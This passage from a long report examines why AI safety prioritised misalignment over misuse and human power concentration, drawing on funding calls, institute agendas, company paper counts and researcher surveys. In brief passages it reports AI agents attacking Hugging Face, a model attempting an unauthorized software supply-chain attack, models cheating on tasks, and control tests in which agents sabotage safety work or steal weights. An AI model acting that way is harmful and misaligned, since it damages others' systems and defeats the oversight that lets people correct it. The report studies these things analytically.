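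Open Philanthropy thought new approaches might be essential, because it saw an "important and salient possibility" that no approach then under discussion would work for superintelligent systems. Yet it set a higher bar for funding moonshots, much as the grantmaker in the example does for theories. Other reasons for that bar may also have been that it expected few good proposals or had seen too many bad ones. It didn't reject all theory, since one of its favorites was a mathematical method for estimating how often a model will do something rare and terrible.

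Experiments had other advantages. Deep learning produced today's most capable systems, so the advisers' doubts about the relevance of MIRI's theory look well founded. In a discussion of Ngo's 2026 retrospective *What just happened?*, an early contributor to the theory called it an extremely fun field of mathematics and philosophy but wrote that it had little connection to the AI systems companies are now building. Another participant replied that only a few people had ever seriously tried to find simple theories of intelligence, and that physics may also have seemed confusing until people understood it.

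Ngo (2026) gives a different account of the methods that won. In a companion post, he argues that a "pragmatic" style of alignment research helped the three leading AI companies push toward general AI in the name of safety. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power* quotes him as saying that the community traded clear thinking about AI for "conformity to the ML ontology", meaning the concepts of machine learning. If he is right, companies may have welcomed experimental work because it was useful to them, regardless of how easily grantmakers could judge it. Experimental work was relevant, commercially valuable and easy to evaluate, so its success doesn't show how much each factor contributed.

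### Misalignment over misuse

The timing makes it hard to argue that funders first chose misalignment because the work was easy to evaluate. When Open Philanthropy made AI a major priority in 2016, the best-known research program on misalignment was MIRI's, and Open Philanthropy was still uncertain about it after 100 hours of study and eight outside reviews. *Concrete Problems* proposed experiments that were easier to judge, and misuse had no similar list, so ease of evaluation may have helped misalignment somewhat in the following years, but by then arguments and theory had already sustained the priority for more than a decade.

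Work on misuse has since become at least as easy to evaluate as work on misalignment. A hacking test has a clear pass or fail. A test of biological misuse can compare how well novices plan a dangerous procedure with and without a model's help. Tests for misalignment are often harder to interpret, because someone has to work out why the model misbehaved. Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025), the detailed guide to the same call, suggests that researchers investigate whether apparently deceptive models are "just role-playing". If grantmakers had mainly wanted clear results, they would have had good reason to move money from misalignment to misuse.

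The guide also compares the two threats within a single type of experiment, in which researchers look for inputs that make a model break its developers' rules. They can study cases where a user deliberately asks for something harmful or cases where nobody intends any harm. Both are about equally easy to evaluate, because researchers can count how often the model misbehaves. Open Philanthropy wrote that it cared more about the unintended cases, and that it was "more interested in safety" than in security against adversaries. This seems to reflect a preference between threats rather than a preference for work that is easier to evaluate. The preference was not absolute, because another area in the call covered removing a model's knowledge of virology so that it could not help people build biological weapons.

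The funder may have been dividing the work among its teams rather than ranking the threats. In 2026 Coefficient Giving issued a separate call for biosecurity proposals, warning that AI could make it easier for bad actors to develop new biological weapons. Someone who read only the technical safety call would underestimate how much the organization cared about misuse.

Other recent calls include work that is hard to measure. Coefficient's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, which closed in January 2026, covered research, training and other projects to reduce catastrophic risks, although it can take years to find out whether a policy paper changed anything. Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) describes another Coefficient call, worth $10 million to $30 million, on how AI will affect health and wellbeing, especially in poorer countries. It covers research, policy work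 and field-building rather than new AI tools, whose results are easier to count. Coefficient seems willing to accept considerable uncertainty when it considers a subject important. Schmidt Sciences' *Request for Proposal, Science of Trustworthy AI* (2026) is limited to technical research, with grants that can reach $5 million or more, but it covers risks from advanced AI in general, and its summary doesn't single out misalignment.

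Legibility may matter more for power concentration, partly because it depends on who judges the work. According to MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, fellows who work with the funder's technical team interview outside experts and assess a project's importance, neglectedness and tractability in writing. One of their mentors, the grantmaker Jake Mendel, used to do research at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. Someone with that background can judge an experiment on deceptive models far more accurately than a plan to make coups harder. In the terms of the example, their error variance might be 1 for the experiment and 16 for the plan, even if a political scientist would find the plan easy to assess. A funder could test this by hiring people who have studied coups and military command. If unfamiliarity has limited funding for work on power concentration, these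 hires should find more proposals that meet the same standard.

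## Whether existing institutions lock the priority in

A funder can hire an expert on coups within a few months, but moving much of a field to a different threat takes far longer because people have to learn new subjects, find new mentors, and rewrite tests and rules. If switching is hard enough, misalignment could remain the field's main concern even after most researchers have come to think another threat deserves more of their time.

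If lock-in is strong, people keep working on misalignment however much better the alternative becomes. If it is weak, they switch once the alternative's advantage outweighs what they would lose by switching, so the field responds to new arguments, but late and only in part.

### What a change of threat costs

Suppose a misalignment researcher expects T useful years before powerful AI arrives and would need s years to retrain for another threat. If a year's work on that threat is worth r times a year's work on misalignment, she does more good by switching only if r(T − s) is greater than T. If retraining takes two years, r must be above 1.25 when she has ten years left and above 3 when she has three. So people who expect powerful AI soon have the strongest reason to keep working on misalignment, even if they think the field chose the wrong threat.

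Some skills transfer so well that retraining takes little time. If an interpretability researcher needs three months to switch from hidden goals to secret loyalties, r only has to be above 1.09 with three years left. But someone who wants to draft laws on who may command an automated army has to understand constitutions and military command, and few machine learning researchers do. An organization can avoid some of this retraining by hiring a mixed staff. Britain's AI Security Institute has hired specialists in cybersecurity, biology and social science as well as machine learning, according to its *Our Research Agenda*, so it can change the balance of its work without retraining everyone.

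A newcomer has no old skills to lose, but she needs a mentor, and mentors mostly teach what they already do. One commenter on *What just happened?* described this happening in AI control, Redwood Research's specialty. Redwood had taken it up for reasons specific to its own position and the state of the field at the time. But small grants and training programs pushed newcomers to start experiments by "Day 3", and many copied Redwood's projects without learning why Redwood had chosen them. The commenter thought they should have spent six weeks reading and writing first, and that their mentors would probably have agreed. Redwood has since shifted more of its attention to other projects. This is one person's impression, but it suggests how an agenda can keep gaining people after its originators have partly moved on.

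Benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, also make it easier for researchers to stay with alignment. The AI Security Institute's *Benchmark Design and Evaluation* describes them as a way to turn alignment's abstract problems into measurable tasks. Once a benchmark exists, a student can show progress on it and a reviewer can check the result. Researchers who moved to power concentration would have to build new benchmarks, and some of what they care about is hard to test. Testing a model could show whether it helps a user plan a coup, but not whether a parliament can still restrain a president.

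The software behind the benchmarks is easier to reuse. The AI Security Institute gives away Inspect, a tool for running evaluations, and its researchers have built copies of an AI company's computer systems to test control methods. In these copies, an agent might try to sabotage safety research or steal the model's weights, the numbers that make it work. A human insider could try the same things, and the institute plans to study how far defenses against people also work against AI agents.

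Risk categories in company policies and laws are another obstacle. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published policies for monitoring dangers from their models. Developers test for skills such as designing biological or cyber weapons, and for those that would help a misaligned model escape oversight. These tests cover misuse and misalignment but reveal little about whether a company's own leaders could use an obedient model to gain power.

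A company can add a threat category by rewriting its own policy. Changing a law takes longer, though laws often leave room for interpretation. The EU's AI Act requires evaluations of general-purpose models, for example, but in 2024 standards bodies still had to work out what that meant. Other rules don't last long. President Biden's order that companies share test results with the government ended when President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

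Shifting work from misalignment to misuse looks fairly easy, because the staff, tools and rules already cover both. People who can search models for secret loyalties can also move easily to work on power concentration, but the move is hard for anyone who wants to work on courts, legislatures or armies.

### What companies have reason to pay for

A company that moves its safety team to another threat may also have to give up research that improves its products. The clearest case is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses people's comparisons of a model's answers to train it to give the kind they prefer. Researchers developed RLHF partly for safety, but it also makes chatbots much more helpful.

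Delaney and colleagues found 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Of these, 39 percent were about improving human feedback, 24 percent about interpretability, 13 percent about robustness, which includes resistance to hostile users, and 11 percent about safety evaluations. Only three papers dealt directly with AI systems that seek power, and none dealt with keeping untrusted systems under control or with risks from interactions among AI systems. Their count covered accidents and misuse but had no category for people concentrating power, so it doesn't show how much the companies worked on that problem.

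Safety research can affect a company's reputation, its regulatory compliance and the usefulness of its products. Work on human feedback helps with all three, since it makes a model less offensive, less likely to explain how to commit a crime and better at following requests. Work to prevent power-seeking could make a model less valuable, because customers want agents that make long plans and persist until they succeed. Commercial incentives therefore support the part of alignment that improves today's products much more than they support work on the founders' original worry.

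The same reasoning suggests that companies have little to gain from work on human power concentration. A company that limited what its executives could do with its models might win some public trust, but customers would not get a better product. It might even lose government customers that wanted completely obedient models.

Incentives don't explain everything companies do. Anthropic produced most of the interpretability papers, and Delaney and colleagues thought this might reflect the company's values and history. They also expected companies to avoid research that deliberately creates deceptive models, since it could alarm the public and invite regulation, but thought Anthropic might continue anyway because its researchers had pioneered it. In both cases, the interests of a company's early staff may have lasted despite little commercial reason to pursue them, much like a founder effect.

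The count leaves out unpublished work, and this gap may have grown. The head of Anthropic's scalable oversight team, which studies how people can supervise AI on tasks too hard for them to check, wrote in 2026 about publishing less, partly because some of the team's work made models more commercially valuable. If other teams do the same, a count of papers will increasingly miss the research that companies have the most reason to fund. RLHF has become standard practice. A search made for the 2026 dataset of the field's history found 25 papers about it from 2021 and 1,777 from 2025.

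Richard Ngo, who worked at DeepMind and then OpenAI, argues in *What just happened?* that the term "alignment research" has lost most of its meaning because the work became commercially useful. People preferred the answers of a small OpenAI model trained with RLHF to those of a model more than 100 times its size. ChatGPT grew out of WebGPT, a web-browsing model that its lead researcher had justified partly as a way to make AI more honest. At DeepMind, a team led by a safety researcher applied RLHF to a chatbot called Sparrow. Demis Hassabis, the company's chief executive, had expected the method to be too simple, but later said, "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot." Anthropic's first paper presented a general-purpose assistant as a way to study alignment, but Ngo objects that Anthropic had to build the assistant before it could align it.

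He thinks many of the researchers were rationalizing. For instance, some argued that rapid progress now would use up the easy improvements and so prevent a more dangerous jump later. People could apply this argument to algorithms, investment or public awareness, each time assuming that something else would slow AI down. Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF, has defended the work and argued that ChatGPT would have had a similar effect if OpenAI had trained it on examples of good conversations instead of RLHF. Ngo considers the result with the much smaller model strong evidence against this.

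The head of the Anthropic team accepted many of Ngo's examples but not his conclusion, arguing that progress on alignment would "basically inevitably" speed up commercialization because many of the faults customers notice are alignment faults. The team head also thought Ngo had said too little about the benefits, namely that current agents could do a great deal of damage but mostly don't, and that most still write out their reasoning in language people can monitor. Ngo answered that nobody can reliably work out what would have happened without the research. They did not settle whether the research did more good than harm, but both accounts imply that companies would pay for much of it even if misalignment were not the most important threat.

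A researcher at a Prague group that studies systems of many interacting agents raised a different problem. At a retreat in early 2023, the group noticed several easy ways to make language models more capable and kept quiet about them. "You get ~zero credit for steps not taken," the researcher wrote. The group had trouble keeping staff and raising money for the next few years, although its funding has grown since the start of 2026. If employers and donors reward only what people build, groups that hold back will tend to shrink relative to groups that don't, whatever anyone thinks about the threats.

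Company spending on a research area can also give everyone else a reason to leave it. Delaney and colleagues wrote their review partly to help donors and governments avoid paying for work that companies would do anyway. As companies hire more people for human feedback research, an extra person does less good there and relatively more on a threat that no company can profit from addressing. Companies may therefore be locked in while universities and foundations are freer to move than before, provided they take the companies' spending into account.

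Incidents can change the companies' incentives too. Delaney and colleagues expected little corporate research on interactions among AI systems, partly because nobody knows whom to blame when several companies' agents cause harm together. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were all OpenAI's, so it was clear which company was responsible.

### Organizations closed and the priority remained

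Three well-known centers of work on AI risk closed or changed focus in 2024. The Future of Humanity Institute closed in April. In May, OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team, which was less than a year old and was supposed to get a fifth of the company's computing power over four years. MIRI moved from technical research to communications and policy.

There is little sign that misalignment became a lower priority afterward, as it should have if the priority had depended on these organizations. Jan Leike, who had co-led the Superalignment team, moved to Anthropic and said he would continue his safety research there. The 2026 dataset includes 24 organizations founded in 2024, more than in any other year, though its coverage of early years is thin. Many of the 24 specialize in interpretability, evaluations or the security of AI systems. People can apparently keep a priority going after its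 early institutions are gone, because they take their skills and contacts with them.

These cases are a poor test of whether an institution can change which threat it prioritizes, because none of the three gave up misalignment for a threat it considered worse. MIRI gave up its technical methods but continued to warn about misaligned AI by other means. The Future of Humanity Institute had studied a wider range of threats than the other two, so its closure may even have made it harder to compare threats.

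### A new name for Britain's institute

The British government deliberately changed the mission of an AI safety organization. Its *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) set out plans for early tests in four areas: abilities that malicious users could exploit, effects on society (including bias, discrimination and loss of privacy), the strength of safeguards, and the risk of losing control of AI. In the foreword, the technology secretary warned that AI could "further concentrate unaccountable power into the hands of a few", but none of the four areas dealt with that danger directly.

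On February 14, 2025, a new technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government announced in *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* that the institute would gain a team on criminal misuse and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle said that its work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that it had focused on security from the start. *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic to help transform* (Meyer, 2025), published in Fortune, presented the announcement as a significant change in Britain's approach. But ten days later, a minister told Parliament that the risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them (Parallel Parliament, 2025).

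The institute published its new research agenda that spring, and the trade association techUK (2025) summarized it on May 6. The table compares it with the 2023 plan.

| Threat | 2023 plan | 2025 agenda |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Cybercrime, biological and chemical weapons, disinformation, safeguards | Cyber misuse, dual-use science, criminal misuse, safeguards |
| Misalignment | Tests for loss of control | Autonomous systems, control, alignment |
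| Social harm | Bias, discrimination, privacy, manipulation | Manipulation and emotional attachment to AI |
| Structural risk | Hard-to-measure effects of AI on society | A new program on societal resilience, covering unstable markets and overreliance on AI |
| Human power concentration | A warning in the foreword | No separate area |

The government dropped bias from the institute's work, expanded work on crime and kept misalignment. If anything, the institute now does more about misalignment than it planned in 2023. UKAuthority's *AI Security Institute sets out research roadmap* reports a growing emphasis on safeguards, alignment and control. Later in 2025, the institute launched a fund for research on misaligned AI with partners that included OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the Canadian government. The first round awarded more than £27 million to over 60 projects, with up to £1 million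 for each, according to the institute's *The Alignment Project*. The institute's *Grants* lists a separate fund that covers misuse, weak safeguards and disruption to finance, healthcare and energy, and offers at most £200,000 per project.

The money for alignment may not last. In *Our priority research areas*, the AI Security Institute expected to reopen applications for alignment funding in the summer of 2026, but it has since said that a similar program that year is unlikely. It continues to work on both misuse and loss of control. In mid-2025 it was recruiting for its criminal misuse team (UKTN, *AI Security Institute targets cybercrime in hiring push*, 2025). By early 2026 it was also building a team to study how AI agents could cause harm, because accounts of how people might lose control of AI were much less developed than those for cyberattacks and biological weapons. In October 2026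 it published on its blog, *Updates on AISI's work*, two studies of AI models for biology and an investigation of why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted an unauthorized attack on a software supply chain during an incident at the institute.

A minister was therefore able to remove one subject from a public institute's mission in a single announcement. The government did not argue that bias had become less harmful, so the removal was a political choice about the institute's purpose. The removal is evidence against strong lock-in, at least in organizations that answer to a minister. The reason misalignment survived is less clear. Ministers may have found the evidence convincing, or the institute may have kept misalignment because so many of its staff were experts in it.

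Some evidence suggests that staff brought their earlier interests to the institute. One of its first plans for alignment was based on debate, in which two AI systems criticize each other's arguments and a person judges between them. Geoffrey Irving and two colleagues had proposed debate in 2018, when he was at OpenAI, and he later became the institute's chief scientist. He may well have been right about debate, but another chief scientist would probably have started with a different approach.

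The lack of a program on human power concentration is less surprising. The AI Security Institute is now part of the Cabinet Office, close to the center of government, which is an awkward place to study how a government might abuse AI. But it keeps some of its research objectives secret, so it may do more work on the subject than it publishes.

### Why interest in power concentration grew

The 2026 EA Forum post about longtermists' shift away from extinction, under which MacAskill published his small poll, also gives reasons for the shift, which its writer collected by asking people in the community. It separates developments that could justify giving more weight to human power concentration from social causes that could not.

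Alignment looks more promising than many people expected. Ten years ago, it seemed possible that AI would not understand human goals at all. Today's models can usually work out what someone wants from a short, vague request. When they misbehave, people can often understand why, as when a model cheats to finish a task. More people also work on alignment now, so an extra person probably helps less. But the post appeared in May 2026, two months before the attack on Hugging Face. If people shifted their focus to power concentration because alignment looked easier, the attack should have shifted some of them back.

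Another reason is the speed of progress. If AI became superintelligent within days, nobody would have time to take control of it, and if it took many decades, governments could adapt. At a speed in between, a few people may see what is coming and plan to control it before governments are ready. This concern follows naturally from giving up the sudden jump in *Superintelligence*, as many researchers had by 2020. Interest in power concentration became prominent only several years later, which is the kind of delay that weak lock-in would produce.

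Changes in American politics after 2020 better explain some of the delay, because researchers could not have responded to them sooner. The writer thought the federal government had become unusually hostile to safety laws and less respectful of the separation of powers. Weak laws could let company executives gain unusual amounts of power, and a president who ignores limits on his office might abuse AI himself.

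The social causes are different because they can change people's minds without giving them a good reason. The struggle over OpenAI's board made the ambitions of AI leaders vivid, even to people who should already have expected them. Political division made democracy feel more urgent. The coalition concerned about AI had also come to include many people who care little about the very distant future and find a dictator more believable than human extinction. This gave longtermists an incentive, perhaps an unconscious one, to emphasize dictators. The writer also admitted to deferring to the general mood without fully understanding the reasons for it.

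The writer was still unsure whether the two dangers were similar in size. Extinction is permanent, while dictators have so far always died and most attempts to change the distant future have failed. AI could let a ruler live indefinitely, but it could also upset any balance of power the ruler established. MacAskill replied that AI safety was never mainly about extinction in the sense that matters to longtermists. He argued that AI would still spread to the stars after a takeover, so what matters is who guides the future. If he is right, a permanent human dictatorship and an AI takeover are similar kinds of loss, and the threat of extinction is no reason to give misalignment special weight. Another commenter disagreed, thinking extinction the most likely result of a takeover.

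I find the argument about speed most convincing because it explains how a person could seize power, rather than only why people have begun to worry about it. The change in American politics makes the danger more urgent but may not last, and the case that alignment has become easier has been weaker since July.

### A late and partial shift

Strong lock-in does not fit what happened at the 2026 summit. Many of the people there who wanted more work on human takeover had jobs in AI safety, and their skills and connections gave them good reason to defend the existing priority. But opinions are easy to change, and by the headcounts given earlier, the shift in effort has barely begun.

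Even without lock-in, the field would need time to close the gap. If 30 people work on power concentration and their number doubles every year, they will need about five years to match the 1,000 who work on alignment and control. The size of the gap in 2026 is therefore weak evidence about lock-in, and the growth rate over the next few years will be more informative. New recruits are the best group to watch because they don't have to retrain. If they say that power concentration deserves more work but still mostly join alignment teams, the likely obstacle is a lack of mentors and jobs in that area.

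For now, the evidence favors weak lock-in. Researchers' views have changed, but more slowly than the arguments, and the allocation of people and money has changed much less than the views. Part of this is ordinary delay, since some of the best reasons for the shift are only a year or two old. Something closer to strong lock-in is most likely at AI companies, because they will want useful alignment research for as long as they sell AI.

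The new priority could also become path dependent. MacAskill has warned that social movements tend to get stuck on old ideas, as when environmentalists oppose nuclear power, and he expects effective altruism to face the same pressure. In an exchange with him, Wei Dai raised a similar worry about the newer causes. Dai thought that advanced AI might naturally concentrate power, and that nobody might find a good solution without a long pause in AI development. He worried that a movement to solve the problem would give people jobs, status and identities that depended on having solutions, and that they might then resist the conclusion that only a pause would work. MacAskill answered that even a short delay is valuable. If the benefit grows with the logarithm of time, going from six months to a year helps as much as going from ten years to twenty. He also thought that some useful work didn't need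 a delay at all. This is a reasonable case for starting now, but people who build careers on the problem may still find it hard to admit failure.

The few dozen people who work on power concentration today are in roughly the same position as Yudkowsky and Bostrom in the early 2000s, because newcomers will learn the problem from their examples. Many of the available mentors know how to search a model for hidden loyalties, but few know how armies or courts have resisted a coup. A student who joins in 2027 may therefore learn to think of preventing dictatorship mainly as a matter of finding faults in models.

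## What people outside the founding network worried about

Nobody can rerun the history of AI safety with different founders, so the closest substitute is to look at people who thought about dangerous AI without guidance from Yudkowsky, Bostrom or their organizations. Some wrote decades earlier, and others came to the subject late in their careers as mainstream AI researchers. Scholars of AI ethics built a separate field around the same technology.

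### Warnings from the 1950s and 1960s

Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, told an audience in Manchester in 1951 that thinking machines would probably soon outstrip human abilities. At some stage, he said, "we should have to expect the machines to take control". He credited this idea to *Erewhon*, an 1872 novel by Samuel Butler. In a BBC radio talk the same year, he mentioned one safeguard, turning off the power at strategic moments, but he proposed no research on the problem.

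Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), worried first about people using machines to concentrate power. In *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), he discussed a reviewer's idea of a machine that could govern whole societies. He thought the main danger was that a group of people might use it to "increase their control over the rest of the human race". He did not expect such a machine to seize power by itself.

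By 1960 a checkers program had learned to beat the man who wrote it, and Wiener's emphasis had changed. He warned in *Science* that machines may act too fast for people to step in, so people need to be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". He imagined a military machine that learns from war games and then wins on points at the cost of national survival. His concern is very close to the modern idea of misalignment.

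I. J. Good, a statistician who had broken German codes with Turing, argued in 1965 that machines able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". The first machine smarter than people would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good did not dwell on that condition, and most of his paper is about how to build the machine. He thought human survival depended on building it soon, a position much like Yudkowsky's in 2000.

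None of these men was influenced by the early organizations, whereas Yudkowsky and Bostrom both built on Good's argument. So the founders' worry was not a personal quirk, and someone else would probably have raised it if they had not.

But people who worried about a threat did not always put it first. Wiener ranked one threat highest in 1950 and wrote mainly about another in 1960, and he also campaigned against military research and warned trade unions about automation. Arthur Samuel, who wrote the checkers program, replied to Wiener in *Science* that a machine has no will of its own and only carries out what people put into it. Joseph Weizenbaum, who built the early chatbot ELIZA at MIT, feared in the 1970s that people would let machines make decisions that call for human judgment, and that governments would use speech recognition for surveillance. In the 40 years between Wiener's published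 warning about losing control and the opening of the Singularity Institute, hardly anyone made the problem a career.

### Russell, Hinton and Bengio

Stuart Russell seems to have begun worrying about AI on his own and encountered the network's ideas later. His mid-1990s AI textbook with Peter Norvig already discussed what would happen if the field succeeded. In 1998 he proposed that machines could infer what people want by watching them, which later became the basis of his approach to alignment. The textbook's third edition, from around 2010, cited Yudkowsky's work on Friendly AI, so Russell knew the founders' arguments by the time he began to warn the public in 2013 and 2014. He also often quotes Wiener's 1960 warning, so he had at least two routes to the same concern.

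Geoffrey Hinton is the best example of someone who changed his mind because of the technology. When he left Google in May 2023, he explained that he had long expected AI smarter than people to be decades away. Large language models convinced him that digital systems might learn better than brains do, partly because thousands of copies can share what each one learns. He had certainly heard the founders' argument before. The New Yorker's 2015 profile of Bostrom describes the two men talking at a meeting in London, where Hinton said he was pessimistic about AI because "political systems will use it to terrorize people". He kept worrying about political misuse of AI for another eight years, and added loss of control only after new evidence. In 2023 he still warned about false information, lost jobs and malicious users.

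Yoshua Bengio was closer to the network. He spoke at a Future of Life Institute conference in 2017 and praised Russell's book *Human Compatible* on its cover in 2019. By his own account, ChatGPT made him take the danger seriously over the winter of 2022 to 2023. He had encountered the arguments years earlier through books and colleagues, but now he expected them to matter sooner. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a nonprofit that tries to build safer AI, with backers including Open Philanthropy, Jaan Tallinn and the Future of Life Institute.

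These accounts give the merit explanation some support, because Hinton and Bengio did not need the network's jobs or money and had reasons to dislike the conclusion. They are weak evidence about AI researchers in general, because the people in them are cited for having come to agree. The winners of the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honor, are a fairer sample, because the committee chose Hinton, Bengio and Yann LeCun for their work on deep learning. Hinton and Bengio now fear losing control of AI, while LeCun, who has the same expertise and has seen the same evidence, thinks the fear is misplaced.

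### Surveys of AI researchers

A much larger sample comes from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace. In October 2023 it wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues, offered each $50, and described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025) reports that 2,778 people responded, or 15 percent. Only about 10 percent of those asked had given a great deal of thought to the social effects of machines smarter than people, so few can have come from the safety field. The questionnaire was less independent of that field than the respondents were, since Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund paid for the research.

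A random group of 1,345 respondents rated how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserves over the next thirty years. The table shows the share who chose "substantial" or "extreme" concern for each.

| Scenario | Share |
|---|---|
| AI makes it easy to spread false information, such as deepfakes | 86% |
| AI systems manipulate public opinion on a large scale | 79% |
| AI lets dangerous groups make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses | 73% |
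| Authoritarian rulers use AI to control their people | 73% |
| AI worsens economic inequality | 71% |
| Automation leaves most people economically powerless | 47% |
| Bias, less human contact, loss of meaning, and two misalignment scenarios | Each between 30% and 71% |

Grace and colleagues also rank the scenarios from most to least extreme concern. A powerful AI that causes a catastrophe because its goals are "not set right" comes seventh, and AIs with the wrong goals that gradually reduce people's role in decisions come tenth.

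Deepfakes may have come first because respondents were thinking about everyday problems, while the safety field thinks about disasters. That doesn't explain why engineered viruses and authoritarian control ranked above misalignment, since both could be disasters too. However, rulers already use AI to watch their populations, and respondents may have been rating how certain a harm is rather than how bad it would be. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell from the answers which one respondents were rating.

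The same people took misalignment more seriously when asked about extinction. In one random group, 47 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance that future AI advances will cause human extinction or something similarly permanent. In another, 51 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance that people's inability to control AI will cause such an outcome. The narrower event can't be more likely than the broader one, but chance could explain the small difference. So either respondents think loss of control makes up most of the extinction risk, or they paid little attention to the wording.

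Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher in Amsterdam who took the survey and later regretted it, made a related complaint in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. He objected that the survey invites speculation about extinction without specifying how it would happen, and that this distracts people from more urgent problems. The omission weakens the survey as a way to compare threats, because a respondent who gives extinction a 5 percent chance might be thinking of a rogue AI, a war or a virus.

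The charge that worried people were overrepresented among the survey's respondents is less convincing. AI Impacts' *FAQ* points out that about 95 percent of those who started the survey finished it, and that the median estimate was still 5 percent among people who had thought little or not at all about the subject. Half of the respondents rated everyday risks before the survey mentioned extinction.

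Respondents were also asked about Russell's argument that an advanced AI will give people exactly what they ask for instead of what they want. More than half (54 percent) called this a very important problem or one of the most important in AI, but they generally didn't think it was more valuable to work on today than other problems. The founders and the mainstream differ most clearly on how much priority the problem deserves, since many researchers accept that it is a problem.

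*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports the rival survey mentioned earlier, in which only 3 percent of more than 4,000 AI researchers named existential risks as their greatest worry. AI Impacts objects that just 4 percent of those invited took part and that O'Donovan and colleagues apparently excluded a fifth of the completed surveys. Even a perfect sample might have given a similar result, because someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5 percent can easily be more worried about something that is already happening. AI Impacts has since surveyed another 1,580 researchers and headlined the results *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, followed by "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought".

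Smaller groups of experts also tend to put human misuse of AI ahead of misalignment. The 272 experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* each picked their three greatest concerns for the next five years from a list of 24. Weapons and cyberattacks were picked by 26.8 percent and power centralization by 23.5 percent, compared with the 12.5 percent expected if the experts had picked at random. Disinformation, the loss of a shared reality and dangerous AI capabilities came next. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers from universities and companies in 2025. Twenty of them counted the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks. They most often raised concerns about power concentration and rapid progress out of public view. Many of the 25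 worked at companies with large safety teams, so they were less independent of the network than the people in the bigger surveys.

People who know more about AI safety tend to worry more. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the experts least familiar with basic AI safety concepts were the least concerned about catastrophe. In the AI Impacts survey, 71 percent of those who had thought a lot about the social effects of very capable machines gave an extremely bad outcome more than a 10 percent chance, compared with 34 percent of those who had thought little. This could be because the arguments are good and studying them makes people more worried, or because people who are already worried are more likely to study them. To test this, someone would have to give the arguments to a random half of a group of researchers and later compare how worried the two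 halves are.

### A Chinese list of risks

China's government shared no founders with AI safety, and its list of dangers is much broader. In September 2024, a national cybersecurity standards committee published an AI Safety Governance Framework. It separates risks from the technology itself, such as opaque models, biased data and weak defenses against attack, from risks in how people use it, such as crime, false content and the manipulation of opinion. Near the end, the framework lists the possibility that AI will acquire resources, copy itself and try to take control from humans.

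By then Chinese experts had already had plenty of contact with the network. *Superintelligence* had been available in Chinese for years, and Russell and Bengio had met leading Chinese computer scientists in October 2023 to discuss extreme risks. The framework's inclusion of a takeover is therefore weak evidence that China reached the idea independently. The takeover's low position is more informative, because Chinese officials knew the argument and still gave most of their attention to security, content and crime. These officials have their own institutional bias. The framework has no entry for a government that uses AI to entrench itself, and a Chinese government framework would be unlikely to include one.

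### AI ethics, a field with other founders

AI ethics and modern AI safety took shape around the same machine learning systems. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui et al., 2026) traces both fields' formal development to the mid-2010s. It traces AI safety's ideas to Bostrom and Yudkowsky, and AI ethics to older research on how algorithms affect society, which gained momentum when systems already in use began to do visible harm.

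Yudkowsky had worried about a machine he planned to build, whereas one of the best-known early studies of bias in AI grew out of Joy Buolamwini's experience with existing software. As a student at MIT, she found that face-analysis software did not detect her dark-skinned face until she put on a white mask. In 2018 she and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial systems that guess a person's gender from a photograph. The systems were wrong at most 0.8 percent of the time for light-skinned men, but up to 34.7 percent of the time for dark-skinned women.

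AI safety and AI ethics still have little to do with each other. In *Mind the Gap!*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from 102,329 papers at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. Only 9.5 percent of the 6,442 used keywords from both fields. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1 percent of collaborations stayed within one field. If the authors who worked purely on safety or purely on ethics had paired up at random, the figure would have been about 50 percent.

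Some of Roytburg and Miller's other results are less striking than they look. The best-connected 1 percent of authors lie on 58 percent of the shortest paths between the two camps, which they take as a sign that the connection is fragile. When they shuffled the labels at random, the figure was still 52.9 percent, so most of the concentration comes from how scientists collaborate in general. About half of the authors with two or more papers used keywords from both fields. Specialists in any two areas of computer science would probably show some separation too.

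Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared the risks discussed in 1,770 AI ethics papers from the field's two main conferences and 1,780 AI safety papers. One of the two researchers read every title and abstract and assigned each paper up to three risks. Ethics papers dealt mostly with discrimination, exclusion and toxic content. Safety papers dealt most often with flaws in how systems are designed or tested, and with the difficulty of monitoring what a model is doing. Unfair management by algorithms and data collection without consent appeared almost only in ethics papers, while self-improving agents and models whose written reasoning hides their real reasons appeared almost only in safety papers.

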